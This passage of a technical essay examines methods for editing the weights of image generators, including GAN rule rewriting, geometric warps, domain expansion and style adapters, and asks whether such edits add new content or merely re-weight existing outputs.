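A real layer does more than multiply. It also adds biases, sets negative numbers to zero, normalizes its signals and rescales them according to the latent code, so no formula gives $\Lambda$ directly. Bau and colleagues keep the direction $d$ from the linear case and search for $\Lambda$ numerically:

$$\Lambda_1 = \arg\min_\Lambda \lVert v_* - f(k_*;\, W_0 + \Lambda d^T) \rVert,$$

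where $f$ now stands for the whole layer, including the nonlinear steps. In the layer described earlier, this leaves 2,304 free numbers instead of 1.18 million.

A pasted object usually covers several locations, each with its own key, and the context examples add more keys. The method has to compress these into a few directions. It first rescales the keys by $C^{-1/2}$, so that common variations count for less. It then finds the directions that capture most of what the selected keys have in common, and multiplies these directions by $C^{-1/2}$ again. For a single key this gives $C^{-1}k_*$, as before, up to a scale factor. The number of directions kept, for example one or ten, sets the rank of the edit.

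In practice, Bau and colleagues got their best results from a slightly different search. They let all the layer's weights move freely for ten steps, then projected the change back onto the permitted directions, and repeated this for about 2,000 steps. The context examples also helped. With only one image to set the direction, the edit that turns domes into trees changed 39.72% of dome pixels instead of 48.65%, though the difference was only about two percentage points for two other edits.

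*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) applies the same method to networks that label images, for example to improve their performance on vehicles with wooden wheels. A classifier assigns labels from a fixed list, so an edit can change which images get a label but can't add a label to the list. The question of whether an edit produces new outputs therefore applies only to generators.

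### Is a horse in a hat new?

In the caption under the picture of the horses, Bau and colleagues write that the edit is "not merely a re-balancing of the distribution of the model", because the training photographs contain no hats on horses and the original generator doesn't draw hats on any horses. They give no count for either claim. The caption reappears unchanged in Bau's doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (2021).

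The claim about the training data is more doubtful. Working horses sometimes wear straw hats, and show jumpers often wear cloth covers over their ears. Two million photographs probably include a few of each, and someone checking a random thousand could easily miss them. It is also unclear which images count, since a helmet on a rider just behind the horse may appear directly above the horse's head.

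Whether this edit counts as re-weighting depends on whether the unedited generator ever draws horses wearing hats. The picture shows twelve horses before and after the edit, and none of them wears a hat before it. Bau and colleagues picked these twelve from 1,000 images in the same way as the pictures of church windows. Finding no hats in all 1,000 would not rule out an occasional one, especially with truncation on. A proper test would need perhaps 100,000 horse images generated by the unedited model without truncation.

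Still, the edit probably did extend the model's range, and the best reason for thinking so holds even if the original generator occasionally produced a hat. If it put a hat on one horse in 50,000, re-weighting could make those few horses common, but they would be the same horses in the same poses and settings. The edited generator instead produces much the same horse as before from each latent code, now with a hat. The hats appear on horses of different shapes and sizes, in varied poses and settings. Re-weighting could do this only if the original already produced hats in all those situations, which is hard to believe when its ordinary samples show none.

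The hat came from a rider the model had already drawn, and the edit did not change any later layer. As with the tree on the tower, those layers could have drawn the image before the edit if an earlier layer had supplied the right feature map. By the definitions used here, a horse in a hat is a new combination of existing components.

Every edit that uses the copy step in the ordinary way takes its target value from a generated picture, so the object must be something the generator can already draw. Another edit adds crowds of people in front of churches. If the crowd came from the copy step, the church model could already draw crowds in some pictures. To give children bushy eyebrows, the user copies a moustache from another generated face.

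Bau's thesis describes the method as merging capabilities the network has learned from data with new rules that come from the user's imagination. He is less exact in MIT News' *Rewriting the rules of machine-generated art*, where he compares it to putting firefly DNA into a plant to make it glow. That comparison fits badly because firefly DNA comes from outside the plant, while the helmet came from inside the model. Switching on one of the plant's own genes in a different part of the plant would be a closer comparison.

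### Smiles, spires and trees

Bau and colleagues measured three other edits on 10,000 generated images each. One replaces closed lips with an open-mouthed smile in a face generator. The other two replace church domes, one with spires and the other with trees. They scored the face edit by the share of images that a classifier labeled as smiling, and the church edits by the share of dome pixels that a segmentation network labeled as spire or tree after the edit.

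They compared the edits with three alternatives. The first changes all the weights of the same layer without restricting the direction of the change. The second fine-tunes the whole network. The third leaves the generator unchanged and pastes the new pixels into each finished image, using software that matches corresponding points between pictures.

| Method | Smiling faces | Domes to spires | Domes to trees |
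|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 78.37% | – | – |
| Low-rank edit | 84.37% | 92.03% | 48.65% |
| One layer, any direction | 90.94% | 80.69% | 41.32% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 85.78% | 41.16% | 10.16% |
| Pasting pixels | 94.81% | 69.99% | 46.44% |

Judging by this score, the smile edit is re-weighting. More than three quarters of the faces were smiling before the edit, so keeping every smiling face and discarding about a third of the others would also give 84.37%. In the re-weighting formula, this means giving smiles a weight of about 1.5. The score may understate the edit's effect, because a face that goes from a closed-lipped smile to an open-mouthed one can count as smiling both times. But open-mouthed smiles are also common in photographs of faces, so that change could be re-weighting too.

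The spire edit had a much larger effect, but it is still mostly re-weighting. Churches with spires are common, and the model already drew many of them. Some edited images may show a spire on a kind of building that always had a dome before, which would be a new combination if churches are classified that finely. At the level of objects, the edit changes how often spires appear. A 92% change in the pixels can therefore add less to the range of what the model generates than putting a hat on a horse, even though nobody counted the hats.

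Of the three edits, putting trees on towers is the clearest example of a new combination. Bau and colleagues say that it can produce images unlike any in a training set, and that it connects rules the network already has for trees and for towers. At least one such tower exists, on the Decatur County courthouse in Indiana, which Bau shows at the start of his talk. A tree has been growing from it since about 1870. The church photographs may also include a tall tree directly behind a tower, which looks much the same in a flat picture. For this edit also, nobody reports how many such images the unedited model generates.

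The 92% and 49% figures aren't directly comparable, because the spire edit was rank ten and the tree edit was rank one. A rank-ten edit can respond to ten different directions, so it can cover more kinds of dome. The drop may therefore not be due only to the difficulty of drawing something new. Running both edits at the same rank would show how much of the gap comes from rank.

A good part of the gap between trees and spires could also come from the measurement. Pasting pixels did worse on trees than on spires too, at 46% against 70%, even though it doesn't use the generator's layers and so doesn't depend on how well the generator can draw a tree on a tower. The segmentation network learned from ordinary scenes and may be less likely to label something on top of a church as a tree, though trees may also be harder to paste neatly. The tree edit may therefore have worked on more domes than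 its score suggests.

Fine-tuning all the weights changed only 10.16% of dome pixels into trees, but it used a few examples, about 2,000 steps and a small step size, and other settings might have done better. The difference outside the dome is more impressive. Bau and colleagues measured changes there with LPIPS, a distance based on the features of an image classifier, where zero means no visible change. The tree edit scored 0.03 and fine-tuning 0.31. Changing the same layer without restricting the direction scored 0.45, so working in a single layer is not enough to protect the rest of the image.

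Part of that advantage may come from how they set up the comparison. The fine-tuned network and the unrestricted layer learned from the examples alone, with no penalty for changing other images, while the low-rank edit limits such changes through $C$. A fairer test would add a penalty to the other methods, or run a rank-one edit along $k_*$ instead of $C^{-1}k_*$. The latter test would also show whether the correction that preserved the rider in the toy example matters as much in a real generator.

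Bau and colleagues also tested whether the edited images looked real by showing people pairs of images and asking which was more realistic. People chose the unedited face over the one with the smile edit in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons, about what chance would give. They chose the unedited church over the one with new spires 63.8% of the time, so that edit made the images look noticeably less realistic. The researchers didn't run this test on the trees, which are unrealistic on purpose.

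### Making windows darken the table

In the most surprising edit, Bau and colleagues reversed a link the model had learned between windows and reflections, rather than copying an object. Progressive GANs trained on kitchens draw shiny reflections on tables when the room has a bright window. Switching on the window units in such a generator also adds a reflection to the table, even if the table is far from the window. After the edit, adding a window made the table darker.

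The researchers generated 15 kitchens, each with the window units on and with them off, and a user marked the places away from the windows where the reflected light differed. The researchers then searched for a rank-one change to a single layer that would make the table dark in the version with windows and bright in the version without. They ran this search at each layer and kept the layer with the lowest error. The direction of the change came from the search, not from the formula $C^{-1}k_*$. The experiment therefore shows that a rank-one change can reverse the link between windows and reflected light, but it is weaker evidence on whether the formula finds the right change.

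Considered only as a set of images, the result could come from re-weighting alone. Suppose that 40% of kitchens have a window and a bright table, 40% have neither, and the two mixed cases make up 10% each. Giving the mixed cases a weight of 4 and the others a weight of ¼ raises each mixed case to 40% and lowers the others to 10% each. Most kitchens with a window now have a dull table, yet every image in the new set was already in the old one. These figures are invented because Bau and colleagues show only example pictures of this edit. A kitchen with a window and a dull wooden table is not unusual, so the original model may well generate some.

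But re-weighting the images would leave the generator unchanged. If someone switched on the window units in one of the re-weighted kitchens, the table would get brighter, as before. With the edited generator, the table gets darker. The edit has changed how the generator responds to interventions in a picture, and this change doesn't show up in the range of outputs or in how often each one appears. So an edit can do more than re-weight in one respect without adding anything to the range.

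### Spreading a rare bicycle frame

Rashad, Ahmed and Heyrani Nobari (2021) used the same method in *CreativeGAN* to make a bicycle generator more inventive. They trained StyleGAN2 on 4,775 bicycle designs people had made in a design program, along with pictures of separate parts. The generator mostly drew conventional bicycles but occasionally produced something odd. They aimed to find the odd part and add it to all the other bicycles, without a person choosing what to copy.

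Their program generates 1,000 bicycles and gives each one a novelty score. The score is the average squared distance between the bicycle and the 50 most similar training designs, measured in the features of an image classifier. From the 20 highest-scoring bicycles, the program picks out the pixels that contribute most to the novelty. A segmentation network divides the bicycle into seven parts, such as frame, saddle and handle, and the part that overlaps most with those pixels becomes the object to copy. Five randomly chosen bicycles provide the context for the edit, which has rank 15.

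All of this starts from something the generator already draws, very roughly one time in a thousand. Rashad and colleagues describe the aim as making the generator "more likely to generate designs with identified unique components", which is close to a definition of re-weighting.

The edited generator does a little more than re-weight. Re-weighting would give many copies of the few odd bicycles, with the same saddles and handles they already had. After the edit, the odd frame appears on ordinary bicycles whose saddles and handles vary in shape and position. Some of these combinations are probably new, for the same reason as with the hats. The unedited model would have had to generate the rare frame many times to pair it with so many other parts.

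Rashad and colleagues report that the average novelty score over 10,000 images rose in all seven of their edits. It rose in six on a second measure, which compares pixels directly and which they ran on only 100 images per edit. Neither measure distinguishes a new design from a broken one, because a bicycle without a saddle is also far from anything in the training data. Some bicycles did come out with distorted frames or no saddle when the copied frame was very different from the usual ones. Even the more successful frames tended to bend the wheels slightly. New handles caused less trouble, probably because they touch fewer other parts.

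### Edits that failed

Nobody has published a success rate for this method. Bau and colleagues chose the examples above, and MIT News reports that some changes failed and that some rules seem impossible to edit. Bau writes in his thesis that the method "can only change some specific kinds of rules".

The formula may explain why the door in the sky is hard for weight editing too. When an edit changes the response to the key $k_*$, the response to any other key $k$ changes by the fraction $d^Tk / d^Tk_*$ of that amount. A horse's head has features that set it apart from the rest of the picture, so the fraction can be near one for other horses' heads and near zero elsewhere. A patch of sky above a roof may have almost the same key as any other patch of sky. If so, the edit would either put bits of door all over the sky or change very little, if the later layers suppress a door without a wall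 around it. One could check this by comparing the keys for sky just above rooftops with those for the rest of the sky.

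## Giving cats the ears of rabbits

All the edits described so far took their new object from a picture the model had already generated. In *Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN*, Wang, Bau and Zhu (2022) instead let the user create a new shape by stretching a few generated pictures. The edited generator then applies that shape to every picture it makes. Their edits included giving cats the long ears and narrow faces of rabbits, giving horses the backs of camels, and curling the roofs of houses. Most of their experiments use StyleGAN3, a later version of the generators that Bau and colleagues edited.

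### From dragged points to new weights

The user clicks on a point in a generated picture, such as the tip of a cat's ear, and drags it to where it should be. A standard warping method uses a handful of these points to compute a smooth displacement for all the other pixels. The user repeats this on five to ten cats, skipping any whose ears are hidden, and uses no photographs of rabbits.

Wang and colleagues first continued ordinary GAN training on the warped pictures, which failed with fewer than ten images. They succeeded by training the weights so that the latent code of each original cat produces the warped version of that cat.

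On its own, this training overfits. The generator reproduces the ten examples but often draws blurry ears on other cats. StyleGAN feeds a code into each of its layers. The early codes mostly control shape and pose, and the later ones control colour and texture. To fix the overfitting, Wang and colleagues keep an example's early codes and replace the later ones with random codes. This gives a cat of the same shape with different fur, so the user's warp still fits, and ten drawings can produce any number of training pairs.

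In the cheapest version, only one layer changes, and its weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + UV$, where $U$ has 50 columns and $V$ has 50 rows. Training solves

$$\min_{U,V}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(G(s_i,t;\,W+UV),\; T_i(G(s_i,t;\,W))\big)\Big],$$

where $s_i$ is the shape code of example $i$, $t$ is a random texture code and $T_i$ is the user's warp. Putting hats on horses used a direction computed from the layer's keys, which protected its other responses. Here the search chooses both $U$ and $V$, and only the unwarped parts of the example pictures discourage it from changing anything else.

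Changing the second layer worked best for the outline of a face, and changing the ninth worked best for ears and noses. Edits of rank one or five didn't produce crisp ears. A rank-50 edit takes about 0.6 MB to store, compared with 60 MB for the whole generator. Apart from saving storage, limiting the rank matters little when the random textures are used. On cats, the LPIPS distance from the desired result was 0.30 for the rank-50 edit and 0.28 when all the weights could change. Without the textures, the distances were 0.35 and 0.40, so limiting the rank does reduce overfitting, but the textures reduce it more.

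### Looking for the warped cat in the old generator

Nobody searched the unedited horse generator for hats, but there is at least one such search for cats. Wang and colleagues drastically warped a generated cat and then tried to reproduce the warped picture in two ways.

In the first, they kept the weights fixed and used latent projection, starting from the original cat's code and searching an extended latent space called $W^+$. StyleGAN normally sends the same code to every layer, but in $W^+$ each layer can receive a different one, including combinations that ordinary sampling would never produce. The best match the search found was a cat with bigger eyes. In the second, they kept the code fixed and trained the weights, and the generator reproduced the warped cat correctly.

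$W^+$ includes every ordinary latent code, because it allows the same code to be sent to every layer. So if no choice of codes in $W^+$ gives the warped cat, no ordinary latent code does either, and re-weighting could not have produced it.

The search can fail even if the original generator can make the image, because it moves downhill from one starting point and can get stuck. Wang and colleagues show the search for only one picture and give no success rate. Latent projection could not recover a Progressive GAN's own images, so it would help to test this search, too, on an image known to be in the generator's range. A good control would be to start again from an ordinary cat and search for an unusual cat that the generator had made from another code.

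Better searches do get further. *Drag Your GAN* (2023) describes a method that also works in $W^+$ with fixed weights, but on StyleGAN2. It moves the chosen points a small step at a time, finds where they ended up, and repeats this up to a few hundred times. This probably helps because comparing whole pictures gives little guidance when an ear tip has far to go: an ear that has moved a tenth of the way hardly overlaps the target any better than before. With this method, a lion opens its mouth much wider than in any natural photograph, and a car gets a greatly enlarged wheel. Somebody who had tried only ordinary projection might have declared both shapes out of reach. (Both still used the extended space, so neither result shows that ordinary sampling would ever produce such a lion.)

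Another reason for suspicion is that other researchers have used $W^+$ to make a face generator reproduce pictures that have nothing to do with faces. Their generator was an older StyleGAN, but if $W^+$ can represent such pictures, it would be odd if it could not represent a cat with a distorted face.

The edited generator draws the new shape on cats that were not among the examples. This matters much more than its success on the examples, because a network with millions of adjustable weights can probably fit one picture of almost anything.

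Even so, I would bet that rabbit ears were outside the old range, mostly because of experiments that push a generator along a single direction in its latent space. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, looked for directions that zoom, shift or recolour BigGAN's images. A Persian cat grew for a while as they zoomed in and then stopped, however far they went. Sports cars changed from red to blue, but fire engines didn't. How far they could push an attribute depended on how much it varied in the training photographs, and real cats' ears differ from each other much less than they differ from a rabbit's.

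Ear length also allows a better test than a search. One could generate 100,000 cats without truncation, measure their ears relative to their heads, and see how the lengths are distributed. Suppose the average is 1, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the edited cats have ears of length 2. If the lengths followed a bell curve, only about one unedited cat in $10^{23}$ would have ears that long, ten standard deviations above the average. The real distribution may have a fatter tail, but one could see from the measurements how it falls off, whereas a count of hats only gives zero.

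### How well the shape carries over to other cats

Wang and colleagues measured four edits on cats, two on horses and two on houses. For each edit, they made ten training examples and held back five more, then compared the edited generator's picture with the user's warp. The table gives LPIPS distances, where lower is better. "Few-shot training" means continuing GAN training on the warped pictures, and each of its cells shows the best of four such methods.

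| Method | Cats, edited part | Horses, edited part | Houses, edited part | Cats, rest of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-50 edit with random textures | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Few-shot training | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Few-shot training with random textures | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Copy-and-paste rewriting, rank one | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Warping the finished picture | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

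Few-shot training does badly even outside the edited part, because it only requires the model's pictures to resemble the ten examples as a group. It doesn't pair each warped cat with its original, so the model changes fur and backgrounds as well. The copy-and-paste method of Bau and colleagues leaves the rest of the picture alone but hardly changes the shape, and raising its rank to 50 doesn't help.

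The scores have some weaknesses. The new method trains on LPIPS, which gives it an advantage on that measure, although it also beats few-shot training in all three classes on a separate comparison of outlines. The unedited generator has no score, so it is hard to tell how much of the warp each method achieved. The test is also small, with only five held-out pictures per edit, some of which were used to choose the layer.

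The last row is the most interesting for the question of novelty. This method finds matching points between a new cat and the ten examples, then moves the pixels of the finished picture accordingly. It doesn't change the generator, and it does better than the edit on cats, but worse on horses and houses, whose sizes and poses vary more. So for cats, the edited generator produces roughly what you would get by generating a cat and then stretching the image.

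The method needs very few drawings. Wang and colleagues trained with one, two, four, six, eight and ten examples, and the score improved little beyond four. With random sets of five, the average for cats was 0.31, against 0.30 with all ten. The figure for houses went from 0.39 to 0.37.

### Adding edits together

Two edits of the same generator can go into one model by simple addition. If $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\theta'_k$ for the weights after edit $k$, the combined model is

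$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \sum_k \alpha_k\,(\theta'_k - \theta),$$

where each $\alpha_k$ sets the strength of one edit. Wang and colleagues combined a new face shape with a new eye shape in this way, and rabbit faces with curly ears. None of the training pictures had both changes. At intermediate strengths the shape changes smoothly, which surprised them, since much of the path lies outside anything the original model learned.

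Adding edits is simplest when they respond to different places. If a nose edit $U_1V_1$ and an ear edit $U_2V_2$ are in the same layer, a location with key $k$ gets the extra response $U_1V_1k + U_2V_2k$. On a nose, $V_2k$ should be close to zero, so the ear edit should have almost no effect. Edits in different layers can't interfere through this sum, but the later edit receives feature maps that the earlier one has altered, so a clean result isn't guaranteed.

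The same arithmetic works in some diffusion models. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes models that have each learned one person's appearance, and reports that the person stays recognisable after as many as four changes are added to a model's weights.

### Is a long ear a new component?

An image can be outside a generator's range without containing a new component. Kang, Kim and Cho (2021), in *GAN Inversion for Out-of-Range Images with Geometric Transformations*, point out that most face generators learn from carefully aligned photographs, so a face slightly to one side is already out of range. They reproduced such faces without changing any weights, by supplying a shifted feature map partway through the network.

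A rabbit ear on a cat falls somewhere between the shifted face and something new. The original generator could already draw the fur, the pink inside and the join with the head. The layers after the edited one are also unchanged, so they must have been able to draw the long ear all along, given the right feature map. But the user supplied the shape, and if no latent code gave any cat such an ear, the shape meets the definition of a new component. "Extrapolation" seems the better description, because at low strength the edit presumably produces ear lengths that the original generator already drew. Wang and colleagues also made cats with cross-shaped noses and cars with square tyres. These are stronger candidates for new components, since cats' noses don't vary towards a cross shape.

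The failures suggest where extrapolation stops working. When Wang and colleagues tried to add a star-shaped sticker to cats' foreheads, the stars appeared in the right place but were blurry. This edit was the purest test of adding a new component among these experiments, because cats have no existing part to stretch into a sticker, and it mostly failed. An attempt to turn the windows of houses into hourglasses changed only a few windows.

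Warping only the left ear didn't work either. They then trained on only the left half of each picture, and both ears changed, although the training had never included a right ear. The two ears probably have similar keys in the edited layer, so changing the layer's response to one changes its response to the other. This helps when the user wants a rule for ears in general. It also means that a cat with one long ear was harder to get than one with two, although once the model can generate long ears, a cat with one is only a new combination of things it can already generate.

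### Shape edits in diffusion models

The closest successor for diffusion models comes from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*. A slider is an adapter, a small low-rank set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model, with a strength that the user can turn up or down. When the user describes the change in words, training aims for

$$P_{\text{new}}(X \mid c) \propto P(X \mid c)\left(\frac{P(c_+ \mid X)}{P(c_- \mid X)}\right)^{\eta},$$

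where $X$ is an image, $c$ the subject, $c_+$ and $c_-$ the wanted and unwanted attributes, and $\eta$ the strength. The bracket plays the role of the weight $w(x)$, so the target is a re-weighting by construction. One such slider repairs hands. Raters found distorted hands in 62% of images from Stable Diffusion XL and in 22% with the slider on, and since 38% were acceptable before, nothing new was needed. The trained adapter only approximates this target, though, and at high strengths it could leave the old range.

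A slider can also learn from before-and-after pictures like those of the warped cats. The formula then no longer applies, because the "after" pictures can show anything. Gandikota and colleagues used this method to change eyebrow shapes and to enlarge eyes to 2.75 times their area. The model could probably produce large eyes already, because they are common in drawings. The researchers also combined up to 50 sliders.

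*DragLoRA* (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2025) comes nearest to repeating the comparison between codes and weights. It drags points in a picture in Stable Diffusion 1.5 by training an adapter for that picture, whereas earlier methods changed the latent (here a partly noisy version of the picture). The score is the average distance between the dragged points and their targets. DragDiffusion, a standard latent method, scored 32.1. Training the adapter alone did much worse, at 48.6, because the picture became distorted. The adapter reached 23.8 with a penalty for departing from the original model, regular updates to the latent and better tracking of the points. But GoodDrag, which changes only the latent during the drag, scored 24.3 with a more careful procedure. Changing weights therefore has nearly no advantage over a good enough search through latents, which is another reason not to conclude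 too much from the cat with bigger eyes.

Several newer systems leave the weights unchanged and give the model the desired shape as an input. *TopoEdit* (2026) warps the latent of an engineering structure and uses a diffusion model to clean up the result. *Prox-E* (2026) warps the original three-dimensional object, then generates the details. This approach suits changing one object, but each new object needs its own warp, whereas the edited cat generator puts long ears on every cat it draws.

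## Adding new image domains and painting styles from outside examples

When a user gave cats rabbit ears, the new shape came from outside the generator, but the fur and colours did not. Two later experiments added much more outside content. *Domain Expansion of Image Generators* (Nitzan, Gharbi and colleagues, 2023) taught a single face generator to draw sketches, elves and particular people without losing its ability to draw ordinary faces. *Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2024) trained a model almost entirely on photographs, then taught it to imitate 17 artists using 9 to 50 paintings for each.

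### Latent directions that change nothing

Fine-tuning a face generator to draw sketches usually stops it from generating photographs, because the latent codes that used to produce photographs now produce sketches. To keep both abilities, Nitzan and colleagues looked for a part of the latent space that wasn't needed for photographs.

They worked mainly with StyleGAN2 and its second code $\mathbf{w}$, a vector of 512 numbers. The first layer multiplies this code by a matrix $A$. One can write any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called its singular value decomposition:

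$$A = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T.$$

The right singular vectors $v_i$ are perpendicular directions of length one in the latent space, the $u_i$ are perpendicular directions in the layer's output, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ are numbers that are never negative. If we move the code a distance $t$ along $v_i$, we get

$$A(\mathbf{w} + t v_i) = A\mathbf{w} + t\sigma_i u_i,$$

so a direction with a tiny $\sigma_i$ has almost no effect on the layer. Such a direction can involve numbers that matter individually. Suppose that $A$ just adds two numbers together. The codes $(0.6, 0.4)$ and $(0.9, 0.1)$ then give the same result, so the direction $(1,-1)$ has a singular value of zero, even though changing either number by itself changes the sum.

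StyleGAN2 also feeds the code into its later layers, so a direction with a small singular value in the first layer can still change the image. Nitzan and colleagues therefore moved codes by three standard deviations along each direction and measured the change in the image with LPIPS. The change shrank quickly down the list and was small beyond roughly the hundredth direction, but it never reached zero and there was no clear cutoff. They call a direction "dormant" if it has no visible effect, so dormancy is a matter of degree. They estimate that over 80% of the 512 directions are dormant.

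### One direction for each new domain

A domain here means a kind of image, such as photographs of faces or sketches of faces. To add sketches, one picks a dormant direction $v$. Codes with no component along $v$ (measured from the average code) still give photographs, and codes with a component of 20 along $v$ should give sketches. The rest of the code keeps its meaning, so each photograph has a sketch of the same person in the same pose.

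For $N$ new domains with directions $v_1, \dots, v_N$, the following rule turns a random code into a code for domain $i$:

$$P_i(\mathbf{w}) = \bar{\mathbf{w}} + \sum_{j>N} \big(v_j^T(\mathbf{w}-\bar{\mathbf{w}})\big)\,v_j + s\,v_i, \qquad s = 20.$$

The sum keeps only the parts of the code along directions that still belong to the original domain. Leaving out the last term gives a code for the original domain, $P_0(\mathbf{w})$. Training then minimizes

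$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}_i\big(G(P_i(\mathbf{w}))\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ measures how far an image is from new domain $i$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$, the regularization, protects the original domain.

The horse edit helps explain why this can work. In a layer that receives the code directly, adding $\Lambda v_i^T$ to the weights changes the layer's response only to codes with a component along $v_i$. The photographs' codes have no such component, so the photographs would not change. But training can also change weights that every image depends on, and without regularization it does. When Nitzan and colleagues added "sketch" and "funny" to a dog generator without regularization, ordinary dogs came out as smiling sketches.

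The regularization has two parts, and both apply only to the original domain's codes. One continues the ordinary GAN training. The other runs each code through both the new generator and a frozen copy of the old one, and penalizes any difference between the two images. With both parts, a face generator with 105 new domains had an FID of 2.80 on ordinary faces, against 2.77 before. Among the four generators, FID rose most for elephants, from 2.30 to 2.70, while continuing only the original training for as long gave an FID of 3.91.

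A more obvious design is to give the generator a label for each domain. Nitzan and colleagues tried this with sketches and elves. The generator could still produce ordinary faces, but it gave people in the sketches long, pointed ears, and switching the label from photograph to elf often changed the head pose too.

It matters very little which dormant direction a domain is assigned to. Sketches of dogs came out about equally well on the 200th and the 511th. Using a direction that already does something can tie the new domain to that existing effect. The eighth direction of the face generator mainly turned the head, and after the generator was trained to produce elves along that direction, moving along it changed the person into an elf as well as turning their head.

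### Adding a hundred domains, then four hundred

The new content came from two sources. For 100 of the 105 face domains, the source was CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The user types two descriptions, such as "photo" and "sketch", and CLIP's text network gives the difference between them, $\Delta T$. Its image network gives the difference $\Delta I$ between the new picture and the original one. Training then minimizes

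$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \frac{\Delta I \cdot \Delta T}{|\Delta I|\,|\Delta T|},$$

which is zero when the picture has changed in the same direction as the description. This loss comes from an earlier method called StyleGAN-NADA. No sketch takes part in the training at all, only a score for how much each picture has moved towards one.

The other five domains were individual people, each learned from about 100 photographs. These domains used MyStyle, an earlier method that searches for the latent code whose image is closest to each photograph and then trains the weights to reduce the remaining difference.

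Nitzan and colleagues compared their expanded generator with 15 separate generators, each fine-tuned for a single domain. For ten of the text domains, 32 people gave 1,440 answers about which of two pictures had better quality and fitted the description better. They chose the expanded generator's picture 58.8% of the time. Nitzan and colleagues suspect that the specialized generators did worse because their training settings are harder to get right, so the result doesn't show that sharing a generator improves the pictures. For the five domains that each depict one person, the identity score, measured with a face recognition network, was 0.76 for the expanded generator and 0.80 for the specialized ones. Each score varied by about 0.05, so the loss is small. In both comparisons, the expanded and specialized generators produced about equally varied images.

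Users can also combine the domains by adding their directions, although the generator never trained on two of them together. The usual alternative is to average the weights of two specialized generators, which weakens each effect as the other grows. With separate directions, both effects can be strong at once.

The distance $s$ limits how different a new domain can be. At 5 or below, the generator learned only a few simple features of the target. At 50, images often became blurry or had the wrong colours. For "Marge Simpson", the cartoon character with tall blue hair, the generator drew people with blue skin. Moving only part of the way along the direction afterwards didn't fix this.

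In the largest test, Nitzan and colleagues added 400 domains to the face generator, which probably used up nearly all its dormant directions. Training took 150,000 steps instead of 40,000, and the FID for ordinary faces was 2.83. They show pictures from the 400 new domains but no user study or identity scores, so there is less evidence that all of them work as well as the first 105.

### Which of these domains were new?

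The number of added domains overstates how much of the content is new. One domain added to the dog generator is "Siberian Husky", but a generator trained on photographs of dogs almost certainly produced huskies already. Adding that domain is re-weighting, since it makes huskies available on request. A particular person's face is a less clear case. If the old generator could produce someone very similar, the training only has to supply the details that differ.

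Sketches and Pixar-style dogs are better candidates for new components. But nobody sampled the original generators to check whether they ever produced such images, or searched for a latent code that would produce them.

The FID doesn't replace such a test, because it compares whole collections of images, and a lack of variety can raise it as much as new content can. Compared with the original photographs, the specialized text generators had an average FID of 125 and the ones for individual people 183. By that measure, photographs of one person are further from ordinary faces than sketches and cartoons are. If one could re-weight a face generator until it drew only a single person, its FID would also be very high, even though its range would contain nothing new.

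### A model trained only on photographs

Researchers can more easily argue that content is new to a model if they control its training data from the start. Ren and colleagues estimate that 32.9% of the training images for Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used text-to-image model from 2022, contain art. That is over 191 million images, so teaching this model a painter's style may only bring out what it has already learned.

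They therefore built their own model, Blank Canvas Diffusion. They started with SA-1B, a collection of about 11 million camera photographs with machine-written captions. They removed images whose captions contained words such as "painting" or "sculpture", and then those whose CLIP similarity to a list of art terms was too high. This left 9.11 million images.

The model has the same three main parts as Stable Diffusion. A compressor reduces each image to a small latent and can turn latents back into pixels, a denoising network removes noise from the latent, and a text encoder converts the prompt into a form that guides the denoising. Ren and colleagues trained the compressor and the denoising network from scratch. They used BERT, which was trained only on text, as the text encoder, whereas Stable Diffusion's encoder comes from CLIP, whose training data included plenty of art.

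To teach the model a style, they trained an adapter for the denoising network. Each painting had a caption $C$ describing its content, and a second version $C^*$ that added "in the style of V* art", where V* is an invented word. The training minimizes

$$\lVert \epsilon_{\theta+\theta'}(X_t, C^*) - \epsilon \rVert^2 + 50\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta+\theta'}(X_t, C) - \epsilon_{\theta}(X_t, C) \rVert^2.$$

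Here $X_t$ is the painting with noise $\epsilon$ added, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the original network's prediction of that noise, and $\epsilon_{\theta+\theta'}$ is the prediction with the adapter attached. The left-hand term trains the network to restore the painting when the prompt includes the style phrase. The right-hand term keeps the network's behaviour unchanged when the phrase is missing, much as the frozen copy did for ordinary faces.

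The style score is the average similarity between a generated image and the artist's paintings, computed from vectors that a network produces to describe each image's style. Higher is better. In a test that restyled existing pictures, removing the protective term cut the score from 0.29 to 0.14, perhaps because the style was no longer tied to the phrase. A rank-one adapter scored 0.29 and a rank-64 adapter scored 0.21, although the larger one kept more of each picture's content. A rank-one change in each adapted layer was therefore enough to convey a style.

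When generating new images, the adapter scored 0.34, compared with 0.22 for Stable Diffusion prompted with the artist's name. People preferred the adapter in 76.2% of their choices between the two. But Stable Diffusion's images matched the rest of the prompt better, with a CLIP score of 0.26 to the adapter's 0.21.

The adapter has an advantage in this comparison. Ren and colleagues picked each artist's paintings for their consistent colours, brushwork and content, trained the adapter on them, and scored the results against the same set, whereas an artist's name in a prompt can draw on work from a whole career. The result shows that the adapter learned what those paintings have in common, but not that the photograph-only model has learned more about the artist.

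In a less formal evaluation, the painter Alan Kenny let the researchers train an adapter on 11 of his works. He said that people who know his paintings would mistake some of the results for his. He recognised his gradations of landscape and shape but found the compositions weak.

### Why StyleAligned needs a model that knows art

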